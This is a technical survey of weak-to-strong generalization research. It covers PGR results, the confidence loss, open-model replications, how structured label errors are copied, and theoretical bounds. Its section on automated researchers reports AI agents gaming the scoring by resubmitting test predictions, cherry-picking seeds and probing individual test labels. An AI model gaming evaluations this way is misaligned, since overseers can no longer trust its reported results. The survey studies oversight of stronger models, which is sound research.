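The ViT-B/8 probe is more accurate and gained more over AlexNet, but its PGR is lower because its features could have supported a much larger gain. PGR measures the share of a student's potential improvement that was achieved with weak labels. The ViT-B/8 probe would have needed 67.2% accuracy to match the ResNet-50 probe's PGR. PGR is also more sensitive to changes in accuracy when the gap is narrow. One extra point of accuracy adds 14 points of PGR for the ResNet-50 probe but only 5.5 for the ViT-B/8 probe.

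Both students corrected some of their supervisor's mistakes, but the ViT-B/8 probe still scored 10.7 points lower when trained on AlexNet's labels than on clean ones. Some of this gap might have appeared even if the label errors had been random, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the probes had only about 40 training photographs for each.

### Language, chess and reward modelling

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family that had not been trained as chat assistants. The largest took roughly ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Burns and colleagues converted 22 standard language datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, and balanced them so that guessing would score 50%. They trained each supervisor on half of a dataset and had it label the other half with probabilities. They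 then fine-tuned all of the student's weights on those probabilities.

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes. On the language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model at roughly GPT-2's level typically recovered about half the gap. PGR rose with supervisor size and with student size, and it often exceeded 50% for the largest students. When Burns and colleagues froze the models and trained only linear probes, they saw a similar pattern, with lower accuracy.

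Results were mixed on chess puzzles from the website Lichess, in which the models had to find the best first move. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. In some cases, the student ended up worse at the puzzles than it had been before fine-tuning. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, so the weak labels evidently made some of them worse at using what they had learned.

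Reward modelling gave the poorest results. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chat assistants. On OpenAI's data for ChatGPT, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Burns and colleagues did not establish why this task was so much harder than the language tasks.

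Part of the shortfall arose because the student learned the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once, so it must have been learning a pattern in the errors rather than memorising individual examples. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires clean labels.

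Larger students had more capacity to fit their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, but agreed with them less often. A small model's errors seem hard for a much larger model to learn from limited data. Using artificial errors, Burns and colleagues also found that equally accurate labels can produce very different students.

### The confidence loss

To discourage imitation, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

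$$L(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability the student assigns to "yes" for input $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability. CE is cross-entropy, which penalises the student for differing from a target. The first term moves the student towards the supervisor's label. The second uses the student's own current answer as the target, $\hat f_t(x)$, which is 1 (yes) if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 (no) otherwise. This term makes the student more confident in its current answer, even when the supervisor's label differs. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

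The whole loss is equivalent to training on a single blended target, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x) + \alpha\hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.3, and the student's answer rounds to "no", so $\hat f_t(x) = 0$. In ordinary training the target is 0.9, but with $\alpha = 0.75$ it is $0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.225$, so this example pushes the student further from its supervisor.

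The student still has to learn what the task is from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues therefore started with $\alpha = 0$ and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also reset the threshold for each batch so that exactly half the answers rounded to "yes". Otherwise a student could satisfy the second term by confidently giving the same answer to everything. This adjustment requires knowing roughly how common each class is and is practical only when there are few classes.

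With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, and in a few of the most successful cases it agreed with the clean labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so the gain for GPT-4 is unlikely to come from tuning alone. Small students did slightly worse with this loss than with ordinary training.

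Burns and colleagues tried more conventional protections against noisy labels: a noise-robust version of cross-entropy, stronger penalties on large weights, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. None clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning. Di Salvo and colleagues had more success with alternative losses on human-labelled images. One plausible reason is that such losses discount labels that look out of place, while a small model's mistakes can form a consistent pattern.

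In bootstrapping, the small model labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the largest. With two intermediate models, this improved the performance gap recovered (PGR) on chess, especially for the largest students. It helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where PGR had not fallen as the gap between the models widened.

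Generative fine-tuning improved reward modelling. Before using any preference labels, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, including the replies people disliked. They intended this to make the relevant features more salient. It added roughly 10 to 20 points of PGR, even when PGR was measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have contained hints about good answers.

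### How well a small model stands in for a person

Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the problem they represent. The first is pretraining leakage. A language model's pretraining text contains many human answers to questions like those in the 22 datasets, so the student has already been trained on examples of people doing the task well. A future system might acquire abilities that no person has demonstrated in writing, and these could be harder to bring out. For the largest models, a prompt with five solved examples was competitive with fine-tuning on clean labels for many tasks, which suggests that the tested abilities were easy to bring out.

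The DINO experiment partly addresses this concern, because DINO was pretrained without class labels and its probes still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. But the concern is about knowledge that people lack, and people can recognise and name the classes in this experiment.

The second difference is that a small model's mistakes may be harder for these students to imitate than people's mistakes will be for future models. To test an extreme case of easy imitation, Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer into every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" This gave the student a feature that matched the weak labels exactly, errors included. Average PGR dropped from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it dropped from about 0.8 to 0.046. Real supervision would seldom be so easy to copy, but the result shows that the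 large gains depended on the task being easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's mistakes.

### Replications with open models

Scherlis and colleagues at EleutherAI repeated the language experiments in 2024, using Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 8B (eight billion). PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the models had room to improve. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but its average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another). If the two losses were equally likely to do better on each dataset, the chance of the confidence loss doing better on 16 or more would be only 1.3%. The margins must therefore have been larger on the few datasets where it did worse than on those where it did better.

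Model size may explain the weaker result. EleutherAI found that the confidence loss had also made little difference for the OpenAI models it estimated to be similar in size to its own. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, used the same two models and also found the confidence loss "not particularly effective". With a budget of about 650 weak labels, students averaged 69% accuracy with it and 70% without it. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight benefit. These replications are consistent with the gain for GPT-4 but don't reproduce it.

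EleutherAI also trained probes on Llama's frozen activations, using the weak labels. These probes usually did worse than fine-tuning, unlike the probes trained on human-labelled images. The features may be less suitable here, since even with clean labels, Burns and colleagues' probes were less accurate on language tasks than fine-tuned models.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks, using the confidence loss throughout. The students averaged 75.1% before training and 82.5% after training on weak labels. The supervisors averaged 79.2% and the ceiling was 86.3%, so these averages imply a PGR of about 46%. Students gained more on tasks where their original mistakes differed from their supervisor's. Differences in accuracy between the two models explained part of this relationship,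 but it remained after the researchers controlled for them. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for linear students, a supervisor's usefulness depends on which of its errors the student can absorb.

Goel and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that labels only need to point to a feature the student already has. The weakly trained student was right on 71.9% of test examples where the supervisor was wrong but the ceiling model was right, which fits the idea well. But the student was also right on 42.2% of examples where the ceiling model was wrong and the supervisor was right. Goel and colleagues conclude that the supervisor had passed on knowledge of its own. Some of these successes may be luck, since two training runs of one model rarely make identical mistakes on yes-or-no questions. If the conclusion is right, the ceiling model is not a true upper limit, because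 a student could combine its own knowledge with its supervisor's.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether the useful features come from pretraining. They took 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different stages of pretraining, froze each one, and trained a linear classifier (the student) on weak labels about which replies were more helpful or harmless. Students using early versions failed to beat the weak supervisor, while those using later versions did beat it, and then their accuracy levelled off. Students were more accurate when a probe could more easily read the concept from the frozen features, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data. Some of this correlation is expected because the student and the probe are both linear classifiers on the same activations. Still,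 the experiment shows that training on the same kind of labels can fail or succeed depending on how far pretraining has progressed.

### When PGR gives the labels too much credit

PGR doesn't account for the student's accuracy before training on weak labels. This matters for newer models, which can answer many test questions without fine-tuning. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained OLMo2 and Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions labelled by the smallest model in each family. The paper is mainly about choosing which labels to trust, but it also reports results for randomly chosen weak labels. Instead of PGR, it reports the student's improvement from weak labels as a fraction of its improvement from clean labels, with both measured from its accuracy before fine-tuning. The table compares this measure with PGR calculated from the same accuracies.

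| Student | Supervisor | Student before training | After weak labels | After clean labels | PGR | Share of training gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 85% | 48% |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 83% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 97% | 87% |

The weak labels improved OLMo2-13B by only 0.9 points, about 12% of the 7.4-point gain from clean labels. Its PGR is still 83%, because it was far more accurate than its supervisor before training. The two percentages differ so much partly because the supervisors here had no training on the task. In the experiments of Goel and colleagues, the supervisors had been fine-tuned and were more accurate than the untrained students, and the PGR (46%) was lower than the share of the training gain (66%).

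### AI agents set to raise PGR

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train on weak labels. The team gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the goal of raising PGR on a set of chat preferences, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents ran their own experiments, shared results on a forum, and reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

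Several of the agents' methods used the student's internal activations. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched them without labels for a direction that gave consistent answers when the two replies in a pair swapped places. Such a direction can divide the pairs into two groups, but either end could mean "better", so the method chose the end that agreed with most of the weak labels. It then trained the student mainly on examples where the direction and the weak label agreed. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, favoured labels that were easy to predict from the student's own features.

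The score of 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for the test examples as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Some worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. On coding problems, agents ran the code to find out whether it was correct, so they needed neither the supervisor nor the student. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught gaming the task, but the remaining methods had still been selected using test scores.

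Results on other tasks are better evidence. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human-tuned result on coding. The second-best method achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate for code.

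Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example, then corrects the labels using the student's own preferences. The gain was half a point, within random variation. Sonnet's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their test didn't elicit all of the model's knowledge, since it only had the model choose between A and B in a single token, without reasoning first.

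## Equally accurate labels with different kinds of error

Two sets of labels can contain the same number of mistakes and still produce very different student models. On CIFAR-10, a probe lost more accuracy when 40% of the labels had human errors than when 40% had random errors. Small language models' mistakes also have their own patterns. To separate the effect of such patterns from that of the error rate, Burns and colleagues created artificial labels in which they controlled both.

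### Three kinds of label for one probe

The simplest test used SciQ, a set of science questions, each with a proposed answer that is right or wrong. Burns and colleagues ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and kept the list of numbers it computed for each one. The supervisor and the student were both linear probes on these numbers. They trained the supervisor on 10,000 examples with clean labels, using only the first $k$ numbers in each list. The supervisor then labeled about 13,000 other answers as right or wrong, and they trained the student on those labels, using the whole list.

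The student can reproduce this supervisor exactly by giving the first $k$ numbers the same weights as the supervisor does and the rest a weight of zero. In practice it came close. It was not much more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with it on far more test questions than the supervisor got right, so it had copied many of the supervisor's mistakes. The two did not agree on every question, probably because the student had limited training data and a light penalty on large weights.

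For comparison, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some of the clean labels until their accuracy matched that of the supervisor's labels. The student trained on these became much more accurate than the labels themselves, because nothing in the list of numbers predicted which labels were wrong.

They also tried a mixture, randomly flipping some of the answers of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student reached roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips.

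Suppose that supervisor is right on 80% of the questions, and a random 20% of its answers are then flipped. The student's labels are now right $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of the time. The most likely label for every question is still the supervisor's original answer, so a student that averages out the flips reaches 80% accuracy. The student is then 12 points more accurate than its labels, but it still repeats all of the supervisor's systematic errors, and more labels from the same source would only make it more confident in them. In the least-squares notation, the fit removes most of the random part of $e$ and keeps the part that lies in the span of the features.

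Li and Cai give an exact example for squared error. Each supervisor has an average error of 5, but the student's error is either 3 or 6, depending on whether the student's features can represent the largest part of the supervisor's error.

### Choosing which labels to flip

For each of several language datasets, Burns and colleagues made multiple sets of labels by flipping as many clean labels as a particular small model would have got wrong. Every set was therefore as accurate as the small model's own labels. In one set they flipped labels at random. In others they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident, or the examples it got right with the most confidence. They found that generalisation "can vary wildly depending on the structure of the weak errors," even when the labels are equally accurate.

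Prompt length is an easy pattern to learn. If the longest 30% of prompts all have the wrong label, a student can fit every label by answering correctly on shorter prompts and incorrectly on longer ones. A vote among similar examples doesn't correct these errors, because no long prompt has a correct label.

The two sets based on confidence should affect a student in opposite ways. Flipping the examples the ceiling model finds hardest leaves the clear cases correctly labelled, so the student can still learn the task from them, and it might have got many of the hard ones wrong anyway. If the easiest examples are flipped instead, the wrong labels fall on the clearest cases, where the student's best feature would have been most useful. Burns and colleagues wanted their artificial errors to range from pure noise to adversarial bias, and the set with the easiest examples flipped is presumably the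 adversarial one.

They also point out that it is trivial to choose errors that a student will generalise well from, since randomly flipping labels is enough. Random flips are very unlike the mistakes a person would make when supervising a more capable system, so a high PGR with them is weak evidence about human supervision.

### How copying develops during training

The kind of error also changed how training progressed. With a small model's labels, the student often generalised well at first, then learned that model's errors. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, the student began to fit the errors much sooner. With randomly flipped labels, it often kept improving throughout training.

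A plausible explanation is that the task is more salient to the student than the supervisor's mistakes, so the student learns the task first and the mistakes later. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels would make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. More data from the same supervisor could therefore make the student worse, whereas more data helps the student average out random errors.

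One way to measure copying is to count how often the student and the labels agree on test questions. For yes-or-no questions, let $q$ be the share of labels that are right, $a$ the student's accuracy, and $c$ the share of questions on which both are wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share $(1-q-c) + (1-a-c)$ of the questions, so

$$\text{agreement} = a + q - 1 + 2c.$$

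A student that is always right has $a = 1$ and $c = 0$, and agrees with the labels only as often as the labels are right. Burns and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor's labels are 70% right, the student is 80% right, and the student agrees with the labels on 80% of the questions. Then both are wrong on 15% of the questions ($c = 0.15$), so the student has repeated half of the supervisor's mistakes. If the student's mistakes were unrelated to the supervisor's, $c$ would be 0.06.

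The formula also shows why early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out examples peaks, is difficult without clean labels. When the errors are random, noisy labels still rank classifiers correctly, so agreement peaks at about the right moment. But suppose the student in the example keeps training, its accuracy drops to 75%, and $c$ rises to 0.22 as it copies more mistakes. Its agreement with the labels rises from 80% to 89%, so the worse version scores higher on noisy validation labels.

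On the language tasks, using clean labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 points. Using the weak labels gave only about a third of that gain. The choice of stopping point mattered less with the confidence loss. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, stopping by clean labels was 15 points better than stopping by weak labels with plain training, but only about 5 points better with the confidence loss.

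Burns and colleagues also tried adding random errors to the weak labels, which might have made the supervisor's mistakes harder to learn. The students reproduced the weak labels less closely, especially early on, but their final performance did not improve. The SciQ mixture suggests that this is because random flips leave the supervisor's answer as the most likely label for every question, so a student that averages out the flips still learns the supervisor's mistakes.

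### Why larger students copied fewer mistakes

Students agreed less with their supervisors as they got larger, and agreement fell most on questions the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues saw similar declines on chess and reward modelling. They note that earlier work on distillation, where one network learns to match another's outputs, also found a surprisingly poor match, even when the learning network had enough capacity.

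The trend might reverse when the errors are human mistakes. Pretraining teaches models to predict what people write, including their false beliefs, and larger models are better at this. A larger student might therefore copy more of a person's mistakes and become a human simulator. Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two students are equally good at the task, the one that better imitates its labels will generalise worse.

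Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by writing the weak label into every prompt. Average PGR fell almost to zero, which supports the conjecture, although the confidence loss still gave a real improvement on several tasks. How easily a large model can copy human errors is a separate question, which they suggested testing by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models.

Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the mistakes of popular language models became more similar as the models became more capable. A student cannot correct a mistake it would have made itself, so when the supervisor is also a model, a more accurate supervisor may leave fewer errors that the student can fix.

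### Input-dependent errors in fine-tuned language models

Researchers who work with language data usually call label errors input-dependent or feature-dependent if they depend on the text, and independent if they do not. Dawei Zhu (2025), in *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, compared the two using BERT, a language model widely used for classifying text. To create independent errors, Zhu randomly changed the labels of news articles on four topics. Accuracy dropped only about 10% when 70% of the labels were wrong, which is close to the 75% at which the correct label stops being the most common one.

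The input-dependent errors came from keyword rules for news in Hausa, a West African language. One rule gave the label "Africa" to any text that named an African country or its capital. About half of the resulting labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with clean labels. Other differences between the datasets probably account for part of this gap, since the English set had 108,000 training articles and the Hausa set had only 2,045 short texts.

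The training loss, which is high when a model fits a label poorly, gives more direct evidence. A wrongly labelled training example should have a higher loss than a correctly labelled one. In randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one correct example, this was true about 96% of the time for the English articles with 70% random errors, 77% for a similar set in Yorùbá, and 65% for Hausa, compared with 50% by chance. BERT was therefore fitting many of the keyword errors about as readily as the correct labels.

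Dawei Zhu's findings on early stopping match those from the experiments with weak supervisors. A noisy validation set was good enough when the label errors were independent of the text, but unreliable when they depended on it. In that case, choosing a good model required a small number of clean labels.

However, random errors are sometimes harmful. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) randomly flipped positive and negative labels on Yelp reviews and fine-tuned three models on them. With 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.1% for Llama-2-7B, from 91.3% to 75.5% for GPT-2, and from 94.4% to 57.7% for Qwen2-0.5B, which is below the 60% accuracy of the labels. Qwen2 may have memorised individual labels, and a network that does this no longer averages out their errors. The results also seem to vary considerably by chance, because Llama-2-7B scored higher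 with 30% of the labels flipped (95.1%) than with none.

Khan and Misri (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, keeping the model, texts and number of errors the same. Their model, Laya, reads a message and a question about it, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and picks one of the listed options. They fine-tuned it on 2,818 examples written and labelled by a large language model, then repeated the training with 548 of the labels changed.

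| Training labels | Accuracy of Laya | Accuracy of a simple word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 20% changed to a random wrong option | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 20% changed to the most confusable wrong option | 79.4% | 75.8% |

Laya lost 7.4 points with the confusable errors, more than twice the 3.4 points it lost with the random ones. Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition only once, but four runs with the original labels differed by about a tenth of a point. They used the test questions to identify the confusable options, which could somewhat exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of error.

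These confusable errors are a mild kind of systematic error because they depend on the correct option and not on the wording of the message. On a question with twelve options, the correct label has a probability of 0.8 whether the errors all go to one option or spread evenly over the other eleven. Its strongest rival has a probability of 0.2 in the first case and only about 0.02 in the second, so the relative signal strength is 0.6 in the first and 0.78 in the second. Both values are above zero, so enough data could in principle correct either kind of error. Errors concentrated on one option require more data, and 2,818 examples is a small dataset.

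Language models that label data seem to make concentrated errors of this kind. When Khan and Misri had a model from another family relabel the test questions, it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. It chose the most confusable option in 16 of the 33 disagreements where it was choosing among named options. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a harder task, identifying how two things in a sentence are related. Llama-3-70B mislabeled about half of the examples. Random flips at that rate left every class about half correct, but Llama's accuracy varied widely between classes, and its mistakes reflected relationships between them. Two other language models made similar mistakes, so comparing the labels of several models would probably miss many errors.

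Smaller models trained on such labels can inherit nearly all of the labeller's shortcomings. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, had large language models mark the names of people, places, diseases and so on in text, then trained smaller models on those labels. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed names and false ones.

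| Dataset | Smaller model, clean labels | Smaller model, large model's labels | Large model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

The smaller models did much better than their labeller when trained on clean labels, but scored within about three points of it when trained on its labels. With F1 in place of accuracy, the PGR is 8% for NoiseBench and negative for the other three.

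The best correction also depended on the kind of error. On BC5CDR, which covers diseases and chemicals, roughly half to two-thirds of the labellers' errors were missed names. Merdjanovska and colleagues trained a small model to ignore words that the labeller had left unmarked but the model tentatively identified as names. This raised its average F1 from 69.6 to 70.7. Applying one rule for ignoring doubtful labels to every kind of error lowered the score to 64.4. On NoiseBench, where the labellers more often gave a name the wrong type or marked something that was not a name, the rule for missed names made almost no difference, but a rule for doubtful marked names raised the score from 73.7 to 75.7.

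## Mathematical conditions for beating the labels

In the experiments so far, some students became much more accurate than their labels, while others gained nothing. Since 2024, several research groups have proved conditions under which a student must do better than its supervisor. The proofs simplify the student, usually to a linear model on frozen features, and differ in their assumptions about the supervisor's errors.

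### The disagreement bound

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) study students that predict a number, such as a molecule's solubility. The student has a frozen representation and a class of functions it can compute from that representation, such as all weighted sums of its features. Training picks the function whose predictions are closest to the supervisor's labels in average squared distance. The theorem assumes unlimited training data and a convex class that contains the true function. A class is convex if any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it. Convexity is easy to satisfy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) points out that it holds when developers fine-tune only a model's last linear layer.

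Let $d(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between two functions, $f^*$ the truth, $f_w$ the supervisor and $f_{sw}$ the student trained on its labels. Then

$$d(f_{sw}, f^*) \;\le\; d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_{sw}, f_w).$$

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between the two. For example, if the supervisor has a mean squared error of 0.20, and the trained student's mean squared distance from the supervisor's labels is 0.05, the student's error is at most $0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15$.

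The proof treats each function as a point and the class as a region that contains the truth. The supervisor usually lies outside this region, and the student is the point in the region nearest to it. Because the region is convex, a small step from the student straight towards the truth stays inside it, so the step cannot lead any closer to the supervisor. The angle at the student between the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distances from the student to the supervisor and to the truth then add up to no more than the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth, which is the bound.

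For a linear student, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the bound becomes an equality. This is the projection calculation from the start of the report, and the disagreement is the part of the error that the fit removes.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to cross-entropy and related losses. It also extends the bound to mixtures of $k$ students from a class that isn't convex, with an extra error term that vanishes as $k$ grows. The bound does not extend to error rate, the fraction of questions answered wrongly. If a supervisor is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and the student disagrees with it on 5%, the student could be wrong on between 15% and 25%.

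In simulations, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equalled the disagreement. They then used small transformers to supervise MolBERT, a network pretrained on molecules, in predicting three chemical properties. The gain still rose with the disagreement, but the bound was too optimistic. On one dataset, the student's error exceeded the predicted maximum for all eight supervisors (for the best supervisor, the error was 1.07 and the predicted maximum was 0.90). On another, the predicted maximum was negative for four of the eight, although a squared error cannot be negative. The predictions were more useful for ranking students. On two of the three datasets, the student with the lowest predicted maximum also had the lowest actual error.

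A second theorem accounts for such failures by adding error terms. One depends on how far the truth lies outside the student's class. The others are inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels.

### When the student cannot express the truth

If the supervisor is perfect and the student's features cannot express the truth, every disagreement between them is a mistake by the student. Charikar and colleagues simulated this by having eight-layer networks supervise two-layer ones, and the disagreement matched the student's loss of accuracy. It also matched when two-layer networks supervised eight-layer ones, once the pretraining data was reduced from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250. With less data, the smaller network had learned the better representation, which made it the stronger model for this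 purpose.

An exact formula by Li and Cai shows how much of this a linear student can tolerate. Let $M$ be the disagreement and $A$ the error the student would still have after training on unlimited clean labels. It follows from their formula that

$$M - 2\sqrt{AM} \;\le\; \text{gain} \;\le\; M + 2\sqrt{AM}.$$

With $M = 0.05$ and $A = 0.01$, the gain is between 0.005 and 0.095, so the student still beats its supervisor. With $A = 0.02$, the lower limit is $-0.013$. The gain is certain to be positive only if $A$ is less than a quarter of the disagreement.

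### Neighbours with correct labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) analyse classification directly in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They give each example a set of neighbours, such as paraphrases of a sentence, and consider a student that usually predicts the same class for an example and its neighbours.

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 positive film reviews and gets 800 right, and at least 160 of the 200 wrongly labelled reviews are neighbours of correctly labelled ones. A student that classifies the 800 correctly and treats neighbours alike must also classify those 160 as positive, even though they are labelled negative. So the student is wrong on at most 40 reviews, or 4%, compared with the supervisor's 20%. To copy one of the 160 wrong labels, it would also have to misclassify that review's correctly labelled neighbours, which would make it fit the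 labels worse overall.

Lang and colleagues call this property expansion, and measure it with a number $c$, which is 0.8 in the example. Their condition covers every large enough set of correctly labelled examples that a student of the given type could get right. The neighbours of the set must make up a share of the wrongly labelled examples that is more than $c$ times the set's share of the correctly labelled ones. Within one true class, let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error rate (below one half), $\delta$ the share of labels the student disagrees with, and $\rho$ the share of examples that the student does not treat like their neighbours. If the student fits the labels reasonably well, then

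$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \delta + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho.$$

If the student in the example disagrees with exactly 160 labels, the formula gives $0.16 - 0.04 = 12\%$. It is looser than the direct count partly because it also covers students that get some of the 800 wrong.

The guarantee fails if wrongly labelled examples have only each other as neighbours, as when an annotator mislabels whole clusters, or if the student gives neighbours different answers. Lang and colleagues give the example of a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that works from word counts can reproduce the rule, mistakes included, by putting all its weight on those two words, and its answer then changes when a paraphrase drops "incredible".

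They tested the theory with a similar rule on film reviews from IMDb. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents a text's meaning. They generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4, and used a slightly tighter version of the bound. The errors reported for the student are the worst of five runs.

| True class | Rule's error | Expansion | Predicted maximum for student | Student's error |
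|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The theory correctly predicted that the student would improve on the rule for negative reviews. It gave no such guarantee for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse than the rule. However, this is only one task, and Lang and colleagues could search only approximately for the worst-expanding set. For reviews that the rule left unlabelled, a related theorem predicted that the student would be wrong on at most 37% of the negative ones and 33% of the positive ones. The actual error rates were 16% and 29%.

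*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes that this structure comes from examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor recognises, and a hard one, which it does not. The supervisor labels these examples correctly because of the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them.

### What the strong representation picks up

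Charikar and colleagues place no conditions on the supervisor's features. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, include them. Both models are linear on frozen features, and each has a set of principal directions, which are the ones a finite sample represents accurately. Let $P_w$ and $P_s$ be approximate projections onto the patterns that the weak and strong models can express with those directions, and let $y$ be the vector of $n$ true labels. Xue and colleagues compare the student with a copy trained on clean labels, and prove that for large samples the average squared gap between their predictions is approximately

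$$\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl\lVert P_s (I - P_w)\, y \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

The supervisor cannot represent $(I-P_w)y$, so this part of the truth becomes its error. The student inherits the part of that error that its own principal directions can represent. A large overlap between what the student can represent and what the supervisor cannot is therefore bad for the student, because the labels contain no information about that part of the truth. Using a better supervisor reduces this overlap.

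In one example, the true label $y$ is a random number with variance 1. The strong model has a feature equal to $y$. The weak model's only useful feature mixes $y$ with an unrelated quantity $\zeta$, also of variance 1, and its best prediction is $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$. Its error is $-0.4y + 0.49\zeta$, with a mean square of $0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40$. The strong model has no feature for $\zeta$, so it learns only $0.6y$ from the weak model's predictions, and its mean squared error is 0.16. The disagreement bound gives the same answer, since the two models' predictions differ by 0.24 in mean square and $0.40 - 0.24 = 0.16$.

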